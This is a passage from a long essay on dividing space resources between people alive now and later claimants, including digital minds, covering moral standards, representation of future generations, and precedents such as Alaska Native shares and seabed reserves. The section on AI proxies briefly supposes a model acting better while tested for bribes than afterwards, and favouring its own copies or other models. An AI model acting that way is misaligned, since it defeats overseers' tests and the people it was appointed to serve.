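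If well-being is getting what one wants, digital minds could have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, or unusually strong ones. The strength of preferences is hard to compare between minds, because making all of an agent's preferences ten times stronger would not change any of its choices. Some philosophers instead identify well-being with a list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. A digital mind might maintain more and deeper friendships than a human could, or pursue a project for centuries without losing interest.

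The last route is to change the size of minds. If a mind's well-being grows more slowly with size than the resources it needs, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most well-being from the same resources. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would. It would be a coincidence if the best size were exactly that of a human brain.

A mind might also have a stronger claim because it has higher moral status, even if it wouldn't benefit more. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees that depend on psychological capacities. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman status a *super-patient*. The idea of superhuman status is more controversial than the idea that some minds could benefit more, since many people believe nothing can have a higher status than a human being.

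The nine routes are not equally convincing. Hong (2024) notes in *Group prioritarianism* that some philosophers doubt whether more subjective years in the same period would mean more well-being. Caviola and Saad asked survey participants what share of digital welfare would come from minds with more than a thousand times a typical human's capacity, ten years after the first digital mind. Many participants doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon, and some saw little commercial reason to try. Their doubts about exceptional minds within a decade have little bearing on large numbers of cheap, ordinary minds, or on a division of the universe that will last for billions of years.

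The four standards give different results for super-beneficiaries. Suppose that a trillion of them arrive later, that each gets a thousand times as much well-being as a human from the same resources, and that well-being rises in direct proportion to resources. Applying the priority standard to this case requires a precise version of it. One common version adds up the square roots of everyone's well-being. In an extreme version, only the well-being of the worst-off person counts.

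| Standard | Reserve for the trillion latecomers |
|---|---|
| Equal shares per head | 99.2% |
| Enough for each (one star) | 0.00000005% |
| Priority, using square roots | 99.9992% |
| Priority, considering only the worst off | 11% |
| Greatest total benefit | 100% |

In the extreme version, a human needs a thousand times as many stars as a super-beneficiary to be equally well off, so the 8.2 billion humans receive 89% of the endowment. The square-root version favours the super-beneficiaries because their greater efficiency at turning stars into well-being outweighs the extra concern for humans. So two people who both give priority to the worse off could disagree about who should receive nearly nine tenths of the endowment.

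### Dividing 99.99% and 0.01%

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) Humans receive everything.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries receive everything.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries receive 99.99%, and humans receive 0.01%.

On the total view, (C) is about 99.99% as good as (B). Shulman and Bostrom think it may also be more than 90% as good as (A) from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would make everyone so rich. One ten-thousandth of the endowment is two million galaxies, which would give each of the 8.2 billion people now alive about 24 million stars. People who are unsure which moral view is right can therefore choose (C) and lose little on either view. So can people who are sure but expect to have to bargain with others who disagree.

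Shulman and Bostrom's suggested figure of 90% depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. Suppose that each doubling of a person's resources is equally valuable, starting from an equal share of the sunlight that sustains life on Earth today. Using Newberry's figure for the Sun, an equal share of the whole endowment is 101.7 doublings above that level, and an equal share of 0.01% of it is 88.4 doublings above. Policy (C) is then 87% as good as (A) for humans, close to the suggested 90%.

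The result is completely different if a person's good is proportional to the length of their life, and length of life is proportional to resources, as the critic of *AI 2040* argues. If the whole endowment could keep the present parties alive for a trillion years, 0.01% of it would last them 100 million. Policy (C) would be one ten-thousandth as good for them as (A). Other splits compare as follows:

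| Humans' part | Value on the total view, compared with (B) | Value to humans if each doubling counts equally, compared with (A) | Value to humans if each year counts equally, compared with (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 87% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 99% | 93% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 97% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

If each doubling counts equally, raising the human part from 0.01% to 1% looks like a good bargain, since humans gain six percentage points while value on the total view falls by one. But if every year counts equally, no such bargain exists, because humans and super-beneficiaries both want as much as possible. Someone who valued years in this way should even prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of (A), and otherwise nothing, to getting (C) for certain. It would be hard to make a lasting agreement with many such people.

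Few people seem to value their lives quite like that. Someone can accept that more energy means more years of life and still doubt that the hundred-millionth year would be as good as the thirtieth. Even the smaller share would last for more than a million present lifetimes. The lifespan argument weakens Shulman and Bostrom's claim that humans give up almost nothing under (C), but it does not make (C) worse than what humans have today.

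The split between super-beneficiaries and humans does not by itself determine how much to hold back from the present parties. Humans born later would also need part of the 0.01%. If Newberry's 100 trillion future humans on Earth shared the whole 0.01% equally, each would have about 2,000 stars. If the super-beneficiaries all arrived after the first division, the reserve would have to include their 99.99% and the later humans' part of the 0.01%.

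Hong derives a similar split from a moral theory rather than a compromise. He begins with a world of 100 humans and replaces them one at a time, each with ten super-beneficiaries who have a hundred times the human's well-being. Each replacement raises total and average well-being, so views that rank worlds by either measure favor it. The ordinary priority view also favors it, because ten good new lives outweigh one. All these views therefore rank the final world, which has no humans, as the best.

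To avoid this, Hong gives priority to groups as well as individuals. On his view, adding to a group's well-being does less good the more that group already has. If *x* is the percentage of resources that goes to humans and *y* the percentage that goes to super-beneficiaries who are 1,000 times as efficient, the square-root version maximises √x + √(1000y), where x + y = 100. Humans then get about 0.1%. If the super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get 0.01%, the same figure as in policy (C). If he uses logarithms instead of square roots, each group gets half.

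The match with policy (C) therefore depends on two unknown numbers. The theory has other difficulties too. It needs a way to decide which groups count. Hong also admits that it can favour a few extremely rich royals over an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, if the larger population has more total well-being. And the theory gives people alive now no priority over people born in 2150, because both belong to the same human group.

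### The case for putting present people first

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have reason not to create beings with greater moral status and capacity for well-being than their own. Shulman and Bostrom apply this argument to super-beneficiaries. Once such minds existed, they would have the strongest claim to scarce resources, and humans might have to give up nearly everything. If we have no duty to create these rivals, doing so seems unwise, because we would then be obliged to support them. On this view, the present parties should avoid creating such minds rather than reserve galaxies for them.

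Person-affecting views support the argument, since they treat creating happy people as neutral. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that on such a view, people should create digital minds only if doing so would benefit those who already exist, and probably only if the new minds would not have bad lives.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view has implausible results. It implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and that people may even have a moral reason not to limit it if the costs fall on them. It also protects fewer humans than it appears to, because the non-identity problem means that only people who already exist, or who would exist either way, could object.

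Agar's argument also no longer applies once super-beneficiaries exist. They then have interests like anyone else, and having had no duty to create them does not excuse their makers from sharing. The argument therefore works best as advice to people who can control what everyone builds. If any of thousands of companies could create such minds, the present parties would need either an enforceable ban or a plan for sharing.

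A commenter on *Digital minds are most of what matters* gives a more practical argument. A norm of caring about all sentient beings is useful to humans because it protects them too. But if the norm required humans to give everything they had to future digital minds, they would either abandon it or stop creating the minds. The commenter thinks dividing resources could bring both groups close to their greatest possible happiness, since each group benefits less from extra resources as it gets more. This is a reason for latecomers' advocates to ask for less than everything, though it does not establish how much less.

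Some people feel more loyal to those who are alive now. In one online debate, a participant distinguished loyalty to all existing humans from loyalty to the human species with all its potential descendants, and felt the first much more strongly. Loyalty to existing humans gives no reason to prefer a human born in 2150 to a digital mind created in the same year. Someone who wants to protect humanity as a species needs a different argument, such as Hong's, which doesn't favor present people over later humans.

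Present people have their strongest claim when their survival is at stake. In another debate, a participant did not want to die so that others could reproduce, and hardly anyone would blame them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that planners who allocated energy purely to maximise life-years might choose a year for a digital mind over a day for a human. Protecting humans from this would require very little, since the output of one star could support everyone alive today many times over. The right to continue living therefore justifies guaranteeing present people enough to survive before anything else is divided, but it does not justify their owning billions of galaxies.

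A moderate view would give present people extra weight without letting their claims override all others. If each present person counts as *w* latecomers, the fair first tranche is wP/(wP + N). With a trillion latecomers, a weight of two raises this share from 0.8% to 1.6%, and a weight of ten raises it to 7.6%. A first tranche of 10% would be fair only if each present person counted as about 13.5 latecomers.

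## Who could represent claimants who do not exist yet?

Latecomers will not be there to argue for their claims when the present parties divide the first tranche. They would need a proxy, meaning a person, body or AI system appointed to act for them. After the division, the proxy would also have to defend the reserve, perhaps for centuries, against owners who wanted more.

Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, points out that future people, unlike current voters, cannot choose a representative, tell her what they want, watch what she does, or remove her if she does it badly. If a proxy misunderstood or betrayed them, they could complain only after the damage was done, when the proxy might be long dead.

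### Is representation possible at all?

*Enfranchising the future*, by Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, begins with the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's definition of representation as making present something that is not literally present. On the traditional view, a representative's acts count as acts of the people represented, which is why we say the American people have acted when Congress passes a law. This requires some form of authorisation or accountability, and some match between what representatives do and what their constituents need. Latecomers cannot authorise anyone or hold anyone to account. The match is hard to check because we know little about what they will want, and they will probably disagree among themselves.

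Könczöl (2013), in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy*, argues that future persons hold no actual rights or interests, which is a serious obstacle to representing them. Könczöl proposes building institutions instead on the concern that living people feel for them. A proxy of this kind would represent the present parties' own concern for latecomers, so its support would weaken if those parties stopped caring.

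A proxy's choice could decide whether Ana or Ben is born, which is an example of the non-identity problem. Zwarthoed notes the odd result that representatives always turn out to have spoken for the people their choice produces. Those people's gratitude therefore can't show that a proxy did its job well.

Even if these puzzles have answers, representation could fail in two ways. *The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä 2024) distinguishes misrepresentation, where people describe future interests wrongly, from negligence, where they describe them correctly and then ignore them. Future people cannot contradict someone who speaks falsely in their name, so a dictator can claim to be restoring an empire for posterity. Setälä thinks inclusive public deliberation can correct misrepresentation but may do less about negligence, especially when the living would have to make sacrifices. Dividing space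 would require such sacrifices, because the negotiators would give up every galaxy they reserved.

According to Rutsche (2017), in *Institutions for Future Generations*, the philosopher Anja Karnein concludes that we can represent future generations through a modified form of "surrogate representation". A surrogate has no mandate from the group, so her personal characteristics or the positions she defends must show that she is suited to speak for it. Writers often cite Karnein as a sceptic because she also warns that representatives may use future generations to advance their own agenda.

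Other theorists say that a representative needs recognition only from the relevant audience, such as a court or parliament. This explains how a proxy could be admitted to the negotiations, but in a division of space the audience would be the present parties, who would have every reason to recognise an undemanding proxy. The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen similarly argues that if living people don't care enough about future generations, we can't trust them to choose good representatives, and if they do care enough, no representatives are needed. Zwarthoed replies that having representatives may change what people care about. People who sincerely care today may also doubt that they would turn down a very good offer for the reserved shares in ten years, which is a reason to appoint someone who will.

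### Trustees and reserved seats

In *Representing Future Generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) accepts that future citizens cannot have representatives in the usual sense. He proposes that present generations instead act as trustees of the democratic process. They would make sure that future citizens can still make collective decisions and control their government, rather than try to guess everything those citizens will want. The weaker version of this principle requires each generation to leave its successors at least as much of this capacity as it has itself, while the stronger version requires it to leave them as much as it can without reducing its own.

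Thompson argues that our ignorance about the future is a reason for trusteeship. If we don't know whether people in 2500 will want parks or fuel, we should protect their ability to decide. The same reasoning favours keeping galaxies unowned over choosing a use for them. But the ability to decide is of little use if there is nothing left to decide about, so a trustee for later claimants would have to protect resources as well as decision procedures.

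Some theorists would reserve seats in parliament for representatives of future people. Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that environmentalists should act as a proxy electorate, choosing some legislators to represent posterity. Kristian Skagen Ekeli objected that environmentalists hold too narrow a range of views about what future people need. In his own proposal, every citizen casts two votes, one for an ordinary representative and one for a representative of the future, who must come from a party founded for that purpose. The representatives of the future would hold about 5% of the seats, and a qualified majority of them could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. In a later version, Ekeli drops the special seats and lets any third of the legislators demand a delay or a referendum.

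Elections would make these representatives somewhat accountable, but to living voters rather than to the latecomers they represent. Ekeli (2016) acknowledges that current elections are not necessarily a good way to make legislators serve future citizens. Thompson adds that the number of seats is bound to be arbitrary. A strictly proportional parliament for 8.2 billion living people and a trillion latecomers would give proxies 99.2% of the seats, which nobody proposes. A delay also helps latecomers less in space than on Earth, because a later parliament can repeal a bad pension law but may be unable to recover a galaxy once its owner has left for it.

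This difference also matters for the objection that democracy does not require proxies. *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (Beckman 2023) disputes that a democracy must include future generations to be legitimate. Zwarthoed summarises Beckman's earlier argument that our laws do not bind future people, because each generation has the authority to change the laws it inherits. That is a good reply for most legislation, but it is weaker for a permanent grant of galaxies, because later voters might be unable to revoke the grant even if they had the authority to do so.

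Thompson's model is the tribune of the plebs in the Roman Republic, an officer who stood outside ordinary politics and could veto laws to protect a class with no other representation. He prefers an assembly of ordinary citizens to a commission of experts, because ordinary citizens are probably more like future citizens. Randomly selected citizens may not protect future people, however. Zwarthoed mentions a 2002 citizens' jury on climate policy in Maryland, where five of the eighteen members opposed joining the Kyoto Protocol.

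### Guardians and stand-ins in trust law

Private law has long had to deal with unborn claimants, because people leave property to grandchildren who may not be born for decades. Suppose a woman leaves $900,000 in trust for all her grandchildren. Three are alive, more may follow, and the trustee wants a court to approve new terms. In many common-law countries, the judge can appoint a guardian, usually a lawyer, for the unborn ones. The details vary, but the procedure is roughly this:

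1. The trustee or a relative tells the court that people not yet born may have an interest in the case.
2. The judge considers whether anyone already taking part can speak for them, and appoints a guardian if nobody can.
3. The guardian works out what the new terms would cost the unborn grandchildren and argues their side.
4. If the family reaches a settlement, the guardian may accept it on their behalf, often subject to the judge's approval.
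5. The result binds the grandchildren when they are born, and the guardian's work ends.

In England, the Variation of Trusts Act 1958 allows a court to consent to changes in a trust on behalf of unborn people, normally only if the change benefits them. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, is looser because it lets a court-appointed representative consider the general benefit to living members of the family. If a reserve had a similar clause, its guardian could give up galaxies held for future claimants because living people would benefit.

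Guardians cost money, so the law often lets a living person with the same interest represent the unborn, which is called virtual representation. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the two must have a "substantially identical interest" in the question at issue and no conflict of interest. If the trustee has overcharged the trust by $90,000, a living grandchild has the same interest in recovering the money as an unborn one. But if the question is whether to exclude grandchildren born after today, their interests conflict, because increasing the number of grandchildren from three to six would reduce each share from $300,000 to $150,000.

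A living person could represent latecomers against an official who was stealing from the reserve, but not on how much the present parties should put into it. On that question, living people have a reason to shortchange latecomers, just as living grandchildren have a reason to exclude later ones. The problem would continue after some latecomers had arrived, because people born in 2100 would have the same reason to shortchange people born in 2200.

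In *McArthur v. Scott* (1885), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment did not bind people born after it, because nobody had represented their interests in the case. The heirs of an Ohio landowner had persuaded a court to set aside his will, which left land in trust for his grandchildren, and grandchildren born afterwards sued. By analogy, owners of galaxies might want latecomers to have a proxy, since the proxy's consent would make the owners' titles more secure. But a weak proxy could be worse for latecomers than none, because its consent could give up claims that they might otherwise have brought themselves.

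### Lawsuits on behalf of the unborn

In trust cases, somebody has already left the unborn a share. A few courts have gone further and let people sue for future generations who have not been left anything. In *Oposa v. Factoran*, a group of Filipino children and their parents asked the courts to cancel the government's timber licences. They relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment and claimed to act for unborn generations too. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines ruled that they could sue "for themselves, for others of their generation and for the succeeding generations". Since 2010, the court's procedural rules have let any Filipino citizen bring an environmental case on behalf of unborn generations, as Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report.

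The children won less than the case's fame suggests. The Supreme Court reversed a lower court's dismissal of the suit and sent it back for trial, but did not cancel any licence. The case could also have gone ahead without a claim on behalf of the unborn, because the children themselves would suffer if the forests disappeared.

Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey discuss two other cases that are similar in this respect. In 1997 Chile's Supreme Court struck down the approval of a $350 million logging project, interpreting the right to an environment free from contamination as protecting future generations as well as the present one. In the *Urgenda* case of 2015, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020. Living people also wanted the forests and the climate protected, so neither court had to take something from the living and keep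 it for the unborn. Courts usually leave such trade-offs to legislatures.

In his dissent in New Zealand's case against France over nuclear tests, Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice argued that the court should regard itself as a trustee of future generations' rights, just as a domestic court acts as a trustee for an infant. For latecomers in space, a court would at least be more independent than a negotiator. But judges normally wait for somebody to bring a case, so latecomers would still need a proxy to bring one.

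### Commissioners in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Several countries have created permanent offices to speak for future generations. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. The first commissioner, the judge Shlomo Shoham, could comment on any bill he thought would significantly affect future people, and he had a right to enough time to prepare his comments. Zwarthoed explains that this allowed him to delay legislation, including the state budget, and a blocked budget would have forced new elections. Shoham used this leverage to make the government enact a law on including children with special needs in schools. He could also demand documents that ministries wanted to keep private.

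Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, reports that Shoham, by his own account, worked to keep the widest possible range of choices open to future people instead of trying to determine exactly what they would want. The Knesset appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006. In 2010 it voted to abolish the office, on the grounds that it cost too much and interfered too much with the Knesset's work.

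Hungary's parliament elected its first Ombudsman for Future Generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. The office could investigate complaints, and Rose finds that it was the only body of its kind with access to the courts. It had constitutional protection, but the government had enough votes to replace the constitution. In 2012, the new constitution merged Hungary's four ombudsmen into a single commissioner, with a deputy for future generations. According to Zwarthoed, the deputy worked on more than 400 complaints in 2013 and commented on more than 50 legislative proposals. But the deputy must ask the commissioner to start proceedings and speaks publicly through the commissioner's office.

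Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law, and the office still exists. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, served one seven-year term, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. The commissioner advises public bodies, monitors how they consider the long term, and can make recommendations that they must respond to, but cannot block their decisions.

Rose searched the world's liberal democracies for public bodies with regular access to government or parliament and the task of representing future interests there. The search found 25, in 17 countries, of which 16 still exist:

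| Kind of body | Founded | Still in existence | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guardians, such as commissioners | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Committees of legislators or officials | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Councils of business, unions, campaigners and others | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Five of the guardians disappeared, and new ones replaced two of them. Across all three kinds, the bodies that have ended lasted nine years on average. Only four of the 25 have ever had enough power to force a government to deal with their objections. The two best equipped, in Israel and Hungary, both ended after political quarrels and changes of government.

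There are too few cases to prove that strong powers shorten an office's life, and weak offices may survive because nobody objects to them. Rose measures formal powers, not influence. The political scientists Ludvig Beckman and Fredrik Uggla argue that ombudsmen can be effective without power to compel anyone. Finland's parliament pays close attention to its Committee for the Future, a group of 17 legislators created in 1993, although the committee has little legal authority. But advice works only when people are willing to listen, and a reserve would mainly need a guardian when they were not. The guardian would also have to last far longer than nine years.

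### The United Nations declaration

An international reserve would need a proxy that no single government could abolish. Before the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, Malta proposed a guardian for future generations, who would speak on their behalf but have no power to make decisions. Other governments did not agree, and twenty years later they dropped a plan for a UN High Level Representative for Future Generations. Opponents said it would threaten national sovereignty, add bureaucracy and favour the future too much.

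On 22 September 2024, the UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader set of commitments. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, 2025) describes this as the first time that countries debated what the commitment to future generations involves and agreed on common principles and actions. The declaration is not legally binding. It takes note of the Secretary-General's proposal for a special envoy, but gives nobody the power to sue, veto decisions or hold property on behalf of future people. The General Assembly plans to review progress at its session that begins in September 2028.

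Ideas for stronger follow-up include an ombudsman and regional guardians. Philosophy News' *Democracy and Future Generations* mentions that the European Union has since gained a commissioner for intergenerational fairness. An older proposal is to revive the UN Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to self-government, as a trustee for future generations. Zwarthoed questions the council's record. After the Second World War, the UN made Nauru a trust territory administered by Australia, and Australian and British companies went on mining the island's phosphate, which seriously damaged the environment. After independence, Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice, and they settled in 1993.

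### An experiment with an imagined future generation

Giving someone the job of speaking for future generations may change a negotiation even if that person has no formal power. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested this in a Japanese laboratory in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Participants played in groups of three, and each group represented one generation. Each group chose between an option that paid its members more but reduced what the next group could earn, and one that paid them less but did not reduce the next group's potential earnings. In some groups, the experimenters asked one member to negotiate on behalf of future generations.

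With such a negotiator, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% without one. This is a large effect for such an easy change, and it fits Thompson's claim that people often grow into the role an institution gives them.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes representing latecomers hard. The negotiator knew exactly what the next group wanted, which was more money, and had to argue for it only once, over small sums. The other two members had no lobbyists and could not replace the negotiator with a friendlier one. The study is therefore relevant mainly to Setälä's problem of negligence, and hardly at all to misrepresentation.

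Later studies suggest that the result depends on who is playing. When Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) ran a version of the game in Bangladesh, rural participants chose the sustainable option much more often than city dwellers, and groups with more public-spirited members also chose it more often. In another variant, all participants first imagine themselves in the next generation and say what they would ask of the present one, then return to their own position and decide. This also made sustainable choices more common, without relying on a single spokesperson. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060 and then negotiate with residents who spoke for the present. These exercises dealt with familiar subjects, such as money and local services, and asked participants to imagine other humans.

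### What changes for digital minds

We do not know what future humans will want, but people who defend proxies for them usually reply, as Feinberg did, that all humans share certain needs. A digital mind does not need food, water or fresh air. It would probably need energy, working hardware and some protection against deletion or tampering, though a mind designed for a single task might not object to being deleted when the task was done. Digital minds could also differ so much from one another that knowing what one wants may reveal little about what the others want.

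In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams (2022) propose choosing a proxy whom future people could reasonably be expected to accept. They favour candidates who have knowledge and experience similar to those of future people and are motivated to act for them. Byskov and Hyams conclude that communities already suffering from climate change are the best representatives of future people who will live with it. No living community has this kind of shared experience with digital minds that nobody has designed yet.

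The test is also weak when somebody can choose what the future claimants will think. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be permissible to engineer new minds so that they reliably support certain rights and privileges for existing humans. They think the arrangement could be defensible as a compromise, but that whether it is wrong to manufacture the minds' consent is a separate question. If a company built a trillion minds to approve of everything their proxy had done, their approval would be no evidence that the proxy had served them well. A proxy for digital minds therefore needs some say in their design, or at least a standard of good treatment that does not depend on what they were built to endorse.

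The companies that will make digital minds know the most about them but are poor candidates to represent them. A company would gain if the minds it made worked for little pay and claimed nothing. It might also gain if they claimed a great deal, provided they were loyal and shared their galaxies with it. The same company could argue for small shares while it was hiring digital workers and for large ones just before a tranche of reserved shares was released.

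### Human trustees, AI proxies and mixed boards

An existing AI system might seem a more natural choice than a human. It runs on the same kind of hardware as a future digital mind would, and people could copy or pause either one. It would not become less attentive after a few decades, and it could read every contract that affected the reserve. Before appointing it, examiners could offer it thousands of different bribes in simulation and see which it accepted, which they could never do with a human trustee. But a model that recognised the test might behave better during it than afterwards, and anyone who obtained a copy could also test bribes on it.

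An AI proxy's views would come from its training, so Suleyman's charge of circularity applies to anything it reports about what digital minds want. Its maker might be an existing claimant that stands to gain galaxies. The model could also have its own interests, or act as though it did. It might favour its copies and successors over unrelated kinds of mind, or favour digital minds as a group over unborn humans. Cassel and colleagues observed apparent concern for other models, which could make a proxy conscientious or partisan.

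Human trustees have more familiar faults, since they age, take bribes and tend to imagine latecomers as people like themselves. But courts know how to investigate them, and a human trustee can't be copied ten thousand times. Zwarthoed describes Jane Mansbridge's "selection model", in which institutions carefully choose people who already share the goal, as they do with judges, instead of relying on the threat of punishment. This suits proxies whose constituents can't punish them. However, a board with twenty-year terms would need fifty rounds of appointments over a thousand years, and a few careless or corrupt rounds could lose the reserve.

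A board with both human and AI proxies could limit the harm that either kind does. Suppose a human panel and an AI panel each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a sale of reserved galaxies, and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good one. If both panels must approve a sale and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful sale falls to 1%, while the chance of a wrongful refusal rises to 19%. That is worthwhile when only a refusal can be reversed later. But if the human members just follow the AI panel's advice, the chance of a wrongful sale returns to 10%. Several copies of one model would add no protection either, so the board would need systems from different makers.

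Such a board could also give seats to latecomers as they arrived. This would correct some of the founders' ignorance, but if seats depended on headcount, Clara would again have an incentive to copy herself. The newcomers would also have a conflict of interest with everyone who came after them, so some members would always have to represent only those who did not yet exist.

### What a proxy could safely decide

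A proxy is safest when it keeps options open, as Shoham tried to do, because this requires the least knowledge of what latecomers will want. The clearest example is a veto over selling the reserve. Suppose a company offers to buy a tenth of the reserve for enough money to end poverty on Earth. If the proxy refuses and latecomers would have preferred to sell, they can still do so later, although they cannot help the people who stayed poor in the meantime. If the proxy accepts and latecomers would have refused, they have no remedy. The present parties would do better to pay for such urgent needs from their own first tranche, which would still be enormous.

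A few other powers are nearly as safe. A proxy could demand accurate records of who was using what, sue anyone who took energy from the reserve without permission, and delay changes to the reserve's rules until the public had examined them. These powers should cover only the reserve. The Israeli commissioner's power over the budget gave him influence over school policy, and the Knesset abolished the office partly because of what it saw as interference.

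Some of this protection need not depend on anyone's judgement. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* distinguishes devices that transfer authority to independent bodies from devices that bind elected officials to rules that carry serious consequences if broken. A flat ban on selling reserved galaxies would be a rule of the second kind, and no proxy could be bribed or persuaded to waive it. But someone has to enforce rules and deal with unforeseen cases. For instance, if a reserved galaxy were about to move out of reach, a proxy might have to send a probe there to keep it available. That would be caretaking, as long as sending the probe did not determine who would live there.

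A proxy could not safely choose how latecomers use the reserve. Whether to fill a galaxy with human settlements, a trillion small digital minds or one enormous one depends on what its future owners value, and the choice would determine which owners came to exist. A proxy also should not run the reserve as a business, which is the role the law of the sea planned for a seabed mining body called the Enterprise. It would then have its own revenues and projects to protect. The legal scholar Christopher Stone has considered letting guardians waive future generations' rights when circumstances require it. A judge can check such a waiver in a family trust, where the sum of money is known and there are only a handful of possible grandchildren, but nobody could check one made for a trillion unknown minds with a claim to a galaxy.

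## What happened when resources were set aside for latecomers?

Since 1970, governments have shared out Native land in Alaska, minerals on the deep seabed, positions for satellites, and oil money in Alaska and Norway. Each time, they had to decide what to give people or countries that arrived later. The latecomers' share ranged from nothing to the same yearly cheque as everyone else.

### Native shares in Alaska

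On 18 December 1971 President Nixon signed the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA), which extinguished the land claims of Alaska's Indigenous peoples. In return, according to *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*, new Native-owned corporations received $962.5 million and kept title to 44 million acres, roughly a tenth of the state. There were thirteen regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations. ANTHC's *Annotated ANCSA* (2019) reports that delegates of the Alaska Federation of Natives had approved the bill 511 to 56.

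The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act reserved no shares for people born later. Under the enrolment rule in the U.S. Code, officials listed the Natives who were alive on 18 December 1971, and each person on the list received 100 shares in a regional corporation. Most also received shares in a village corporation. People born after that date could get shares only from relatives, mainly by inheritance.

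The 1971 cutoff still affected people in Utqiaġvik, on the Arctic coast, fifty years later. Anchorage Daily News' *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes a resident named Gatten who had inherited 10 shares in the village corporation from his mother, while each original shareholder had received 100. Original shareholders could apply to the corporation for a plot to build a house on, but Gatten could not yet. He and others his age also had little say in electing the people who managed their ancestral land.

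After sixteen years, Congress reopened the question with *Public Law 100-241* (1988), which declares that each corporation's shareholders "must be permitted to decide" whether Natives born after the cut-off should take part. Under the amended rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 43*, a regional corporation may issue up to 100 shares to each of them, with or without charge. It may also make these shares lapse when the holder dies, give them few or no votes, and forbid holders to give them away. Existing holders must approve in a separate vote before newcomers can share in certain payments that the Act provides for.

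Admitting new shareholders requires a majority of all the voting power in the corporation, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If 60% of the votes are cast, more than five-sixths of them must be in favor. Existing shareholders also have a financial reason to vote no. Suppose a corporation pays $10 million a year to 10,000 shareholders, or $1,000 each, and then admits 5,000 descendants on equal terms. Each payment falls to $667. A shareholder with no children loses a third of the original payment, while a shareholder and two newly admitted children together receive $2,000, twice what the family received before.

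An undated article reprinted by LPSD, an Alaskan school district, quotes people on both sides of the debate over new shares. Gene Makurin, who had run a village corporation in Unalaska, did not want new shares to reduce dividends, and thought children would not understand the shares. Rosita Worl, an anthropologist on the board of Sealaska, the regional corporation for south-east Alaska, replied that under Tlingit law people owned clan property just by being born into the clan. Sealaska's shareholders had split almost evenly in an advisory vote. At that point, only 900 of its more than 16,000 shareholders had become shareholders through gifts of shares.

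They agreed in 2007 to admit descendants who were at least one-quarter Native, and in June 2022 they voted to drop that ancestry requirement (KTOO 2022). The first person to enrol after the 2022 vote already owned one share, a gift from her grandmother. She received 100 more, which she will hold for life.

Giving newcomers lifetime shares, which end when the holder dies, costs existing holders less than giving inheritable ones. If each generation of newcomers is the same size, the number of lifetime shares stays level, whereas the number of inheritable shares would keep growing. The founders' shares pass to heirs, so a descendant may hold both kinds, and families that had many members alive in 1971 keep an advantage.

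At least six of the twelve regional corporations that own land in Alaska have now voted to admit people born after 1971 as shareholders. These are Ahtna, Arctic Slope, Calista, Doyon, NANA and Sealaska. The journalist Meghan Sullivan quotes Ayyu Qassataq, who is Iñupiaq, on how a policy of "you get this and you don't" divides people. Where shareholders have not voted for admission, a child born in 2026 can get shares only if a relative leaves or gives them to the child.

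### Reserved sites on the seabed

The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 declares the minerals of the international seabed to be the common heritage of mankind. Its drafters expected companies from rich countries to reach the best deposits decades before anyone else could, so they wrote a rule that sets sites aside in pairs:

1. An applicant surveys an area large enough for two mines and divides it into two parts of equal estimated value.
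2. The applicant hands over its data on both parts to the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining there.
3. The Authority chooses one part, normally within 45 days, and reserves it.
4. The applicant may explore the other part.

Only developing countries and the Enterprise, a mining body that would belong to the Authority, may use the reserved part. The applicant has a reason to divide the area fairly because it does not know which half it will keep. The reserve grows with every application, so nobody has to decide its size decades ahead. A similar rule for space might require anyone who wanted one galaxy to survey two, so that one could be reserved.

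The rule now applies less widely than the drafters intended. It still covers polymetallic nodules, the potato-sized lumps of metal on the ocean floor. For two other kinds of deposit, the Authority later let applicants offer the Enterprise a stake in a joint venture instead of half the area, and most have chosen to do so. The International Seabed Authority (2026) lists 31 exploration contracts in force at the end of March, of which 19 are for nodules.

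Member states were supposed to provide the Enterprise's initial funding, and contractors would have had to sell it technology. The United States and other industrial countries, whose companies might have competed with the Enterprise, rejected these terms, and a 1994 agreement removed both obligations. The Enterprise must now begin operating through joint ventures.

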